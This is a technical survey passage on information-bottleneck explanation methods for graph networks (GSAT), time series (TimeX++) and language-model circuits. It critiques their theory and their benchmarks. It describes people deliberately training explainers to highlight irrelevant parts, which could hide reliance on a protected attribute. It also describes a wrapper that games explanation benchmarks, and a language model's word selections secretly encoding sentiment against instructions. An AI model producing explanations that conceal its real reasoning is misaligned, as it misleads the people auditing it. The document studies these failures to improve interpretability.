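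During training, GSAT mostly weakens edges instead of removing them. It samples the mask with the relaxed on/off choice at a temperature of 1, which is high. At a keep probability of 0.7, only about 5% of mask values fall below 0.1 and 21% exceed 0.9, whereas the KL formula is for a mask whose values are always exactly 0 or 1.

### The case against size penalties

Miao and colleagues argue that methods with L0, L1 or L2 penalties look for subgraphs that are limited in size and sometimes connected, and that real explanations often don't fit these limits. For example, they note that the groups that stop a molecule dissolving vary widely in size, and that several may be scattered across one molecule. In one of their synthetic datasets, the label is the number of houses in the graph, two or three, so the full explanation has several separate parts. They show examples in which GSAT picks out every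 house, alongside masks from GraphMask, but give no scores for this test.

The argument is strong against fixing the number of parts in an explanation, and against requiring a single connected piece, as GNNExplainer does for a node. It is weaker against a penalty. GraphMask's L0 penalty doesn't fix the number of edges or require them to be connected, and although it grows with the size of the explanation, so does GSAT's penalty. Always keeping the bond that attaches a chlorine atom adds 0.51 bits to GSAT's penalty. A group of ten carbons and nine hydrogens needs at least 19 bonds, including the one that attaches it, and always keeping those 19 adds 9.8 bits. The penalty for the group is therefore 19 times as large, as it would be under L0.

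*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If every keep probability is either r or 1, GSAT's penalty is the number of edges at 1 multiplied by log(1/r). For a model that always predicts correctly, the loss is then lowest when those edges form the smallest subgraph that yields the right label. A penalty on the sum of the mask values has the same solution. The proof describes an idealised version of GSAT because it treats edges at r as absent, whereas GSAT still keeps many of them.

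The smallest subgraph can also be uninformative. Azzolin and colleagues compare a model that checks whether a graph has any edge with one that checks whether every node has an edge. For any graph that passes both checks, a single edge is the smallest explanation of either prediction, so a user can't tell from the explanation which rule the model follows. This problem is less serious when the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, because the smallest subgraph then contains the pattern, and adding back the rest of the graph can't change the answer.

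GSAT differs from a size penalty mainly in how it treats edges that seem unimportant. A size penalty drives their probability of being kept toward zero, and an edge that is almost always removed is unlikely to be found useful later in training. GSAT keeps such edges with probability 0.7, which the prediction loss can still raise. This may make early mistakes easier to correct, but the advantage comes from the high reference rate and has little to do with the size of explanations.

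### A theorem about the true subgraph

Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Suppose each graph G contains a subgraph G_S* that determines the label through

Y = f(G_S*) + ε,

where f is an invertible function and ε is noise independent of G. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for any β from 0 to 1, selecting G_S* maximises the information bottleneck objective. It concerns the exact objective, and GSAT trains on a bound.

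The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β) I(G;Y) − (1 − β) I(G;Y|G_S) − β I(G;G_S|Y).

Here I(A;B|C) is the information that A and B share once C is known. The selection can't change the first term, and the other two can only lower the total, so a selection that makes both zero is optimal. I(G;Y|G_S*) is zero because once the true subgraph is known, only independent noise affects the label.

The problem is the claim that I(G;G_S*|Y) is also zero. The true subgraph is part of G, so G determines it. The term therefore equals H(G_S*|Y), the uncertainty about the subgraph that remains once the label is known, and it is zero only if the label determines the subgraph. Miao and colleagues rely on the noise being independent of G, but the two are no longer independent once the label is known, because a label that doesn't match the subgraph shows that the noise changed the label.

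A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose there are two equally common true subgraphs, one for each label, and noise flips the label 11% of the time. The subgraph carries 0.5 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so selecting it scores 0.5 − β, while selecting nothing scores zero. For any β between 0.5 and 1, selecting nothing is better than selecting the true subgraph.

The theorem holds without noise, but its conditions are narrow because f must be invertible, so each label can have only one true subgraph. If a chlorine atom and a large carbon group can each make a molecule insoluble, two subgraphs share a label and f isn't invertible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example that Miao and colleagues use to motivate their method.

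The optimum is also not unique. Any selection that determines the label, and is determined by it, achieves the same score. Suppose every graph includes one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the label. A selector that keeps the green node for negative graphs and the violet node for positive ones scores exactly as well as one that selects the true subgraph. This is signalling, where the selector conveys the label through which parts it keeps. There are even more ties at the ends of β's range, because the whole graph is also optimal when β is 0 and the empty graph is also optimal when β is 1.

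### How well the edges match known patterns

The main evidence for GSAT is a comparison on datasets where the correct explanation is known. In Spurious-Motif, each graph joins a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to one of three small patterns, and the pattern alone determines the label. In the training data the base matches the label with probability b, so a model can do fairly well by recognising the base, but in the test data the base and the label are unrelated. MNIST-75sp turns handwritten digits into graphs of small image regions, and the correct explanation is the regions that make up the digit.

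The table gives explanation AUC, multiplied by 100, averaged over ten random seeds (five for IB-subgraph). A random ranking scores 50. DIR is a built-in method designed to ignore misleading patterns. "GSAT, tuned" adapts a trained model. All methods use GIN, a common graph network.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask | IB-subgraph | DIR | GSAT | GSAT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
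| BA-2Motifs (house or ring) | 67.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| Mutag (molecules) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 91.0 | 64.4 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| MNIST-75sp | 59.0 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 51.2 | 32.4 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 62.6 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 62.3 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 85.6 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 83.6 |

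GSAT clearly outperforms the other methods on BA-2Motifs, Mutag and MNIST-75sp. On Spurious-Motif, the standard version matches DIR at b = 0.5 and is slightly behind the best other method at higher values of b. The tuned version is well ahead at every value. GSAT is also much faster than IB-subgraph, taking about 15 minutes for 100 passes through a large set of molecules, compared with about 150 hours for IB-subgraph.

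The comparison puts the post-hoc methods at a disadvantage. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask were used to explain an ordinary GIN, which classified only 39% to 40% of the Spurious-Motif test graphs correctly, when guessing would give 33%. That network mostly did not use the patterns, so a faithful explanation of its predictions should highlight the base and would score badly in this table.

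According to Miao and colleagues, a more general weakness of post-hoc methods is that the fixed predictor never learns to work with partial graphs. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask produced good explanations within the first five to ten passes, while their training loss was still high. As the loss fell, the explanations got much worse. A selector trained for long enough apparently finds quirks of the fixed network that preserve the prediction for the wrong reasons, and without known correct explanations, a user can't tell when to stop training.

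The accuracy results cast doubt on Miao and colleagues' claim, drawn from their theorem, that GSAT removes misleading correlations. With GIN, accuracy on Spurious-Motif fell from 52.7% at b = 0.5 to 44.2% at b = 0.9. That is still better than GIN alone, but a model that ignored the base would not be affected by b. The penalty helps to explain the decline. At b = 0.9 the base carries 1.02 of the 1.58 bits needed to name the class, and GSAT lets 70% of its edges through without penalty. A wheel that has lost 30% of its edges still looks different from a tree. With PNA, a more powerful graph network, GSAT lowered accuracy at b = 0.9 from 61.4% to 57.0%. At every value of b, the tuned version of GSAT gave better explanations than the standard one, as measured by AUC, but had lower accuracy, for example 46.6% against 52.7% at b = 0.5.

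### Removing the noise, the penalty or both

Miao and colleagues removed the noise and the penalty from GSAT in separate tests on Spurious-Motif to measure the effect of each. Without the noise, the network multiplies each edge by its keep probability p instead of sampling whether to keep it.

| Version (GIN) | AUC, b = 0.5 | AUC, b = 0.7 | AUC, b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | Accuracy, b = 0.7 | Accuracy, b = 0.9 |
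|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| No KL term | 66.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| No sampling | 59.6 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 42.3 |

Sampling without the KL term gives poor explanations because the network can remove the noise by raising all the keep probabilities towards 1, and so receive the whole graph. The noise in Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck similarly shrank as β decreased.

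Using the KL term without sampling gives worse results than using neither. The likely mathematical reason is that the network can undo a weight of 0.7 on every edge by scaling up its own weights, as it can with any mask that has no noise, so the prediction loss does little to push the important edges away from 0.7. The KL term still penalises any edge that moves, which reduces the differences that would otherwise have ranked the edges. At b = 0.5, the gap of 3.7 points is small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 12.3 points for the version with neither. However, the gap has the same sign at all three values of b and reaches 10.9 points at b = 0.9.

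The size of these effects depends on the network. With PNA, AUC at b = 0.5 was 83.3 for full GSAT and 78.7 with neither sampling nor the KL term, a much smaller difference than with GIN. Without sampling, PNA ranked edges about equally well with and without the KL term, but its accuracy was lower with the KL term at every value of b.

Miao and colleagues then replaced the KL term with an L1 penalty on the keep probabilities. This is among the most direct comparisons of the two kinds of penalty, since the network and the task stay the same. They varied r from 0.9 to 0.1 and the L1 weight from 0.00001 to 1, on Spurious-Motif at all three values of b. The KL term consistently gave better explanations than the L1 penalty, even when the L1 penalty used its best weight.

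The same experiment suggests that the advantage comes from the high reference rate. The best results were usually at r between 0.5 and 0.9. When r was close to zero, where the KL term acts much like a size penalty, AUC was often lower or more variable. As with Sparse IB, a fairer comparison would use a size penalty that keeps p from going too far above or below a target, such as (p − 0.7)², but the experiments didn't include one. With r = 0.7 and p near 0.7, the KL term is almost exactly this square divided by 0.42.

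*i-WiViG* (Obadic, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) represents a photograph as a graph of small windows. When Obadic and colleagues used GSAT's KL penalty on pictures of scenes, the edge weights bunched around 0.5, which made it hard to tell relevant connections from redundant ones. They replaced the penalty with two terms, (p − 0.7)² and p(1 − p), the second of which should push edge weights towards 0 or 1. With the coefficients they report for classification, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum of the two terms is lowest at about p = 0.72. The new loss therefore still pulls every edge towards a single value, but more than twenty times more weakly than an unweighted KL term. They report more faithful explanations than existing methods gave, which could be due to the weaker pull or to other changes in their model.

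### Training on a softened graph

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) criticizes how GSAT implements its theory. In theory, the prediction is an average over many graphs, each with a different random set of edges removed, but in practice the predictor receives one graph whose edges have fractional weights. The two approaches give the same result only if the prediction is a linear function of the edge weights, which isn't true of a graph network with more than one weighted layer.

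Suppose a message travels from one node to its neighbour and back along an edge with a keep probability of 0.7. In the softened graph, the message is multiplied by 0.7 twice and returns at 0.49 of its original strength. With real removal, it returns at full strength 70% of the time and otherwise not at all, so its average strength is 0.7. Activation functions between the layers add further differences.

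Chen and colleagues measured how much the predictions change when random edge weights replace the learned ones. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, the change was two to three times smaller for GSAT than for predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled graphs, which suggests that GSAT's predictions depend less on the highlighted edges than they should. Their method, GMT-sam, averages the predictions over sampled graphs during training, then freezes the selector and trains a new predictor. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5, GMT-sam reached an AUC of 85.5, compared with 74.5 in their rerun of GSAT. Accuracy was 60.1% compared with 47.5%, but that gain depended entirely on the new predictor, since accuracy with the original one was 46.9%.

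GMT-sam keeps the KL penalty, so its results support taking the random removal more seriously. The results omit the tuned version of GSAT, for which Miao and colleagues reported AUCs of 85.6 at b = 0.5 and 83.6 at b = 0.9, compared with 85.5 and 73.5 for GMT-sam. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two papers' runs of standard GSAT differ by several points, but they don't show that GMT-sam finds better explanations than the tuned GSAT.

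### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

The green and violet nodes described above come from *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026). In their synthetic dataset, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue or more red nodes, and every graph also has one green and one violet node. They proved that GSAT can reach its lowest possible loss by giving the green or violet node a keep probability of 1 and leaving everything else at r. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, but the explanation doesn't show this.

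The penalty can even favour such a solution. At r = 0.7, the penalty is 0.51 bits for marking one node and 3.09 bits for marking a real explanation of six parts. Size penalties have the same weakness. The proof also covers SMGNN, a built-in method that penalises the sum of the mask values.

Azzolin and colleagues first produced these explanations on purpose. They switched off the usual penalties and trained GSAT to highlight chosen irrelevant nodes, such as punctuation marks in sentences labelled by sentiment. The explanations matched the chosen nodes almost perfectly, and accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.6%. A company could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

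They then trained GSAT and SMGNN normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. To test an explanation, they put back different parts of the graph that it had left out, and rejected the explanation if any of these additions changed the prediction.

| Dataset | GSAT accuracy | GSAT rejected | SMGNN accuracy | SMGNN rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 100.0% | 59.3% | 98.9% | 86.8% |
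| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Mutag | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Sentences | 84.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.3% |

On the digits, GSAT's information penalty did far better. GSAT highlighted the digit itself, with an AUC of 82.5, while SMGNN often highlighted the background and scored 43.2. On the sentences, GSAT passed every test because it returned the whole sentence as its explanation. SMGNN was more useful there because it picked out emotional words. On Mutag, both methods highlighted single atoms that give little information about the label.

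These rejection rates are only a rough guide. A partial graph can change the prediction just because it looks unlike the training data, so the test may reject some faithful explanations, as Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge. The proof shows that misleading solutions exist, and the results on the digits show that training doesn't always find them. But nothing in GSAT's loss lets a user control which kind of solution training reaches.

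### Unstable explanations and unstable measures

GSAT's high reference rate leaves many irrelevant edges with substantial weights, and the ranking of those edges can be arbitrary. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that graph methods with built-in explanations give different explanations when trained with different random seeds. They attribute this to redundant edges that remain because training only weakly favors short explanations, and they recommend combining the explanations from several trained models.

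In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed explanations back into the same trained models that had produced them, including GSAT, and got different scores for some edges. The scores depend on messages from neighbouring nodes, and masking the graph changes those messages. On BA-2Motifs, scores changed mainly for irrelevant edges, while those for edges in the true pattern stayed stable.

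Tai and colleagues use this difference to clean up explanations without retraining. They run the model twice and lower each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed between runs. With a correction strength of 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.5 ends up at 0.54, below an edge that stays at 0.8. The correction improved explanations across several methods and increased computing time by about 4% to 6%. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead train models to reproduce their own explanations, arguing that the usual training objectives don't match the standards people use to judge explanations.

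Penalizing explanation size more heavily isn't a complete solution. When Tai and colleagues raised the weight of SMGNN's size penalty to 0.5, accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell from about 95–97% to 93%, and at a weight of 1 it fell to 81%. The scores of the true pattern's edges also became unstable.

How well any of these methods scores also depends on the measure. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) tested whether GSAT's predictions stay the same when the unselected part of the graph changes, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. GSAT scored 78 and came second of three methods when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs. It scored 84 and came first when the only change was random edge deletion.

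They found a more basic flaw in a common test of whether the selected edges are necessary. The test deletes each selected edge with a fixed probability, so adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change the chance of deleting a relevant one, and the test doesn't penalise the additions. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score rose slightly, from 18 to 21. On a corrected test that deletes a fixed number of edges, the score fell from 54 to 34.

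## Time series, and selections that give the answer away

Suppose a selector has to explain a classifier's prediction by keeping one time step of a heart recording. It keeps the first step of every normal recording and the last step of every abnormal one. A predictor trained alongside this selector can learn the rule and get every label right, although the values at those steps are not evidence for the label. This is signalling, as with the green and violet nodes in the previous section, and some papers call it encoding.

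### Why neither penalty rules it out

The information bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), permits signalling because the label itself is the shortest message sufficient to predict it. With two classes, that message takes at most 1 bit. If the classes are equally common and the recording determines the label, a Z containing only the label scores 1 − β. No other Z can score higher, since I(Z;Y) can't exceed 1 bit or I(X;Z).

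A selector can signal the label only by keeping time steps, and the penalty also counts the values of those steps. Suppose a series has ten steps, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whichever value is more common among steps 4, 5 and 6. Always keeping those three steps lets 3 bits through and scores 1 − 3β. Keeping step 1 for one class and step 10 for the other lets 2 bits through, one for the choice of step and one for its value, and scores 1 − 2β. The second selection therefore scores higher, although steps 1 and 10 contain no evidence about the label. If a single step determined the label, keeping that step would let only 1 bit through and would score higher than signaling with steps 1 and 10.

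A size penalty doesn't help either, because selecting any one step incurs the same penalty. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for selectors and predictors that train together. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under any penalty that grows with the number of features kept is to keep at most one feature. The paper also tested L2X on images of handwritten digits. L2X kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image.

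### Judging the selection with the original classifier

*TIMEX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a post-hoc explanation method for time series, designed to address signalling. The paper illustrates the problem with a series of independent steps, each +1 or −1, whose label depends only on whether step n is positive. A good explanation keeps step n, but a signalling selector keeps a step with the largest value when the label is 0 and one with the smallest value when the label is 1. In a long series, the kept value is almost certain to be +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it gives away the label.

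Liu and colleagues calculate that this selection lets about 1 bit through and is therefore optimal. That is correct only if the predictor receives the value without its position. A mask that sets the other steps to zero leaves the position visible, so the selection reveals the value of the kept step and, through the label, the value of step n. At least 2 bits then get through, compared with 1 bit for always keeping step n. The example shows that signalling can score as well as the right explanation, but it doesn't show that signalling can score better.

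They fix this by replacing I(Z;Y) with label consistency. The fixed classifier processes the selection, and the loss compares the result with the classifier's output for the original series. Because the classifier's weights don't change, it can't learn a code from the selector. In the example, the classifier depends only on step n, so its output becomes random if noise replaces that step, whatever else the mask keeps.

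But a fixed classifier has never trained on partial inputs, so its output for a recording with most of its steps set to zero may mean little. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether a text has words missing and, if so, returns whichever probability improves the explanation's score. The classifier's predictions and explanations for film reviews stayed the same, yet comprehensiveness for one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best method without it scored 0.38. Comprehensiveness can thus depend on behaviour that doesn't affect predictions for complete texts.

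A common response is to fill the removed steps with Gaussian noise. TimeX, an earlier method, also trains a copy of the classifier to match the original's predictions on the filled series. Liu and colleagues object that training the copy requires access to the classifier's architecture and weights, and that the copy can learn a code, which reintroduces signalling. TimeX++ instead generates a complete new series that is meant to resemble the training data.

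### The loss, term by term

The selector gives each time step of each measured variable a keep probability p and samples an on/off mask. A second network, the conditioner, receives the mask and the whole original series and produces the new series for the classifier. With β as the weight on the mask penalties and γ as the weight on the last two terms, the loss is

L_LC + β [Σ KL(p‖r) + L_con] + γ (L_KL + L_dr).

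- L_LC is label consistency, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence) between the classifier's outputs for the original and the generated series.
- KL(p‖r) is the same penalty as in Sparse IB and GSAT, usually with a reference rate of 0.5.
- L_con is proportional to the average difference between the keep probabilities of neighbouring steps, so it favours unbroken stretches.
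- L_KL is the KL divergence between the distributions of original and generated series.
- L_dr is the mean squared distance between the generated series and a reference series, which has the original values at kept steps and Gaussian noise elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues chose the second term to penalise the mask's size, rather than deriving it as a limit on information. They did this because a step with continuous values carries infinite information, so the exact objective would exclude such a step even if that step alone determined the label. (Adding noise to the kept values would also fix this.) They penalised the number of kept steps plus the entropy of the mask, then rewrote the sum as KL(p‖r). The entropy penalty should push each keep probability towards 0 or 1.

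The rewriting reverses the sign of the entropy. At r = 0.5, KL(p‖r) equals 1 bit minus the entropy of the on/off choice, so it is zero at p = 0.5 and 1 bit at both p = 0 (always removing a step) and p = 1 (always keeping it). It therefore penalises definite choices in both directions equally. L_dr favours keeping steps, because the conditioner can copy a kept value but can't predict random noise. Nothing in the loss directly rewards a short explanation at this reference rate. As with GSAT, the useful output is the ranking of the steps.

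### How well the masks match known patterns

The table gives AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every relevant time step ranks above every irrelevant one. The first four datasets are synthetic, with planted patterns that determine the class. ECG contains real heart recordings, and the correct explanation is the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. The classifier is a transformer. Dynamask fits a mask to one series at a time.

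| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| ECG | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

A selector that used the first and last steps to signal the answer would score badly here, so the synthetic results are decent evidence that TimeX++ mostly finds the real patterns. But when Liu and colleagues explained a convolutional network on FreqShapes instead, Integrated Gradients scored higher than TimeX++ (0.991 versus 0.913).

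There is still a gap in the defence against signalling. The conditioner receives the entire series, so it could simply copy it, and L_LC and L_KL would both be zero whatever the mask. Only L_dr ties the generated series to the mask. Liu and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, with these effects on AUPRC:

| Version | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
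| Without L_LC | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| Without L_KL | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Without L_dr | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

The explanations collapse on all three datasets when L_dr is removed, as one would expect if the conditioner bypasses the mask. Removing L_KL, the term meant to keep the series realistic, has the least effect.

The ECG column is more troubling. Without L_LC, the only term that involves the classifier, the selector learns nothing about the model it is supposed to explain, yet it still scores 0.621, well above TimeX. The QRS interval evidently stands out enough for a selector to find it from the recordings alone, so a high score on ECG is weak evidence that the masks explain this particular classifier.

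By some measures, the series TimeX++ generates are closer to the original data than series filled with zeros, averages or noise. On SeqComb-UV, their KL divergence from the original data was 0.06, against 0.32 to 0.50 for the filled series. On LowVar the difference was small, 0.54 against 0.57 for series filled with averages. By a second measure of distance, maximum mean discrepancy, noise-filled series were closer to the data than TimeX++'s on SeqComb-UV.

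Where no correct explanation was available, Liu and colleagues removed the 10% of steps that ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still separated the classes. This test again gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs. On brain activity recordings from the Epilepsy dataset, removing the same steps lowered the classifier's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) to 0.845 when averages replaced them and to 0.355 when zeros did. Losing information should lower AUROC to 0.5 at worst, so the zeros must have pushed predictions toward the wrong class.

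### From masks to counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a modified input that the classifier assigns to a different class. In August 2026, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, extended TimeX++ to produce these. Without restrictions, a search for a counterfactual often finds tiny, meaningless changes that happen to fool the classifier. The new version therefore confines changes to the mask:

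X″ = X + m ⊙ E,

where a generator proposes the change E. During training, it also adds some detail from a randomly chosen series of the target class. Label consistency now compares the classifier's output with the target class, and a penalty on changes outside the mask takes the place of L_dr. The reference rate drops to 0.1. At that rate, always keeping a step costs 3.32 bits and always removing it costs 0.15, so the KL term does favour small masks.

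On ECG, TimeX++ counterfactuals changed 8.4% of the series on average and reached the target class 84.8% of the time. CoMTE, which swaps in segments from other series, always reached the target class but changed every time step. Its changes were smaller, with an average squared change over the whole series of 0.380, against 0.767 for TimeX++. On SeqComb-UV, TimeX++ changed 51.6% of the series and succeeded 89.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also added random noise to half the steps of counterfactuals from two synthetic datasets, and more than 80% were still classified as the target class. Once trained, TimeX++ is over 100 times faster than the fastest competitor they tested.

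Zheng and colleagues argue that counterfactuals verify attributions, because if changing the highlighted steps changes the prediction, those steps drive it. But they train the selector separately for attributions and for counterfactuals, with different reference rates, so a successful counterfactual tests the mask used to generate it, not the mask used for the attribution. The attribution scores are the same as in 2024.

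They say earlier explainers are still prone to trivial solutions and to inputs unlike the training data. They call signalling "label leakage" and attribute it to retraining the classifier. Their own method needs several settings adjusted for each dataset, which they say may be its key limitation. For example, the penalty on broken-up masks improved the counterfactuals on FreqShapes but made them worse on ECG, where the important patterns lie in several separate segments.

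### Catching a selector that signals

One check is to predict the label from the selected features with a model trained without the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues did this with EVAL-X, a network trained on inputs with a random half of the features removed. Because the removal doesn't depend on the input, the network can't learn that a particular mask indicates a particular class. When EVAL-X predicted digits from the single pixels L2X selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

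They also used this idea to prevent signalling. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks and then trains the selector against that predictor, with an L0 penalty on the size of the selection. For comparison they built BASE-X, which uses the same kind of penalty and the same gradient method but trains the two networks together. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X, while BASE-X's fell from 92.8% to 56.9%. Two radiologists then ranked four methods' explanations of an enlarged heart on 50 chest X-rays (1 is best). REAL-X averaged 1.08, BASE-X 2.29 and L2X 3.57. Since REAL-X and BASE-X share the same kind of penalty, the improvement comes from how the predictor is trained.

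Part of the drop to 11.4% may reflect an unfamiliar input, since EVAL-X was trained on images with about half their pixels, far more than one. Still, one pixel can't contain enough information to identify a digit 96% of the time.

A selector can also signal only part of the information behind a prediction. For example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. A selector can show the right image each time and leave out the troponin result, because its choice of image already conveys that result. In synthetic data with this kind of feature, L2X included the feature for 24% to 62% of inputs, while REAL-X always included it.

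*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a single definition that covers these cases. An explanation encodes if the selector's choice of parts carries information about the label beyond what the values of those parts provide. The definition applies however a method produces its masks.

Their test case uses three fair coins. If the third coin is heads, the label matches the first coin 90% of the time, and if it is tails, the label matches the second coin 90% of the time. A selector that shows whichever of the first two coins matters, but never the third, is encoding. Someone who knows the rule can predict the label from the selection with 90% accuracy, compared with 70% from the value of the first coin alone. Once the first coin's value is known, the choice of coin adds 0.15 bits of information about the label.

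ROAR and FRESH, as Puli and colleagues define them, miss this entirely because they check whether the parts left out still predict the label. Without the relevant coin, the other two don't help predict the label, so both tests give the encoding selector a perfect score. EVAL-X does better because its best possible score always goes to an explanation that doesn't encode. But that guarantee fails once explanations have to be short. When only one coin may be shown, the encoding selector has an average loss of 0.64 bits under EVAL-X, compared with 0.88 for always showing the first coin and 1 for always showing the third. Puli and colleagues therefore developed STRIPE-X, which takes into account the extra information in the choice of what to show, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

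EVAL-X's weakness also appears with real text. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's label for each film review and selected the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, which they counted as a pass because it was within ten points of the classifier's 92.5%. These words may well be evidence about the film, but the selection would be the same for any classifier that gave the same label, so it can't explain how this particular classifier works.

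Language models can also give the answer away when they choose the explanatory words themselves. Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X on film reviews and found that a language model's selections encoded the sentiment even when the model was instructed to avoid this.

### Masks fitted to one input at a time

IBA, GNNExplainer and Dynamask optimise a separate mask for each input and use the fixed model as the predictor. The model isn't trained on the masks, so it can't learn to associate keeping the first time step with class A. L2X and VIBI are also post-hoc, but they lack this protection because their second network is trained on the selector's masks and can learn such a code.

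Masks fitted separately to each input can still encode in the sense of Puli and colleagues. Suppose a fixed model has learned the rule for the three coins, and the mask may keep one coin while random flips replace the other two. When the first two coins differ, the mask that best preserves the prediction keeps whichever one the third coin points to. The third coin then determines the explanation without appearing in it. If the mask could keep two coins, it would include the third, so the tight size limit is part of the cause.

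The optimisation target also matters. When Schulz and colleagues fitted IBA's masks to the true labels, the masks corrected many of ResNet-50's mistakes, so the choice of mask must have carried information about those labels.

Even when the target is the model's own prediction, a search can find a selection that produces the right output for the wrong reason. Hsia and colleagues showed that this is easy when the search has access to the network that scores the explanations. They search a review for a single word that makes the network give the desired label, and the resulting explanations score as well as the classifier's accuracy allows. Fitting a mask to a fixed model is a similar search, and the word it finds may sway the model only when it stands alone, in a text unlike any the model has seen.

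## Finding the parts of a language model that perform a task

A mask can also select parts of a model instead of parts of its input. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and often use it to test methods for finding a circuit, a set of model components that is enough to perform one task.

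The components are a transformer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. Each component takes the sum of all earlier outputs as input and adds its own output to that sum. A circuit can consist of nodes, which are whole heads or MLP layers, or of edges, each of which carries one node's output to one later node. Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads.

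To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of all the other components and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. The replacements usually come from running the model on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. For IOI, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

### Search methods

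Activation patching, the most direct search, replaces one component at a time and measures the effect. ACDC does this for edges, working backwards from the output and removing each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that ACDC is impractical for large models because the number of steps grows with the number of edges. Attribution patching is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once, but the estimates can be poor. Its version for edges is edge attribution patching (EAP).

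Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over all the nodes together, using the same hard-concrete gates and L0 penalty as GraphMask. A second term in its loss keeps the output close to the original model's.

### Adding noise to every head

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gates with Gaussian noise and the L0 penalty with an information penalty. As Schulz and colleagues did for images, it gives each attention head's output h the weight λ and the noise the weight 1 − λ. The noise has the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that head's activations in the current batch. Unlike in their method, each head has a single mask value λ, which stays the same for every prompt. In the version for edges, every edge has its own λ. The version for nodes masks only attention heads, so the MLP layers stay intact.

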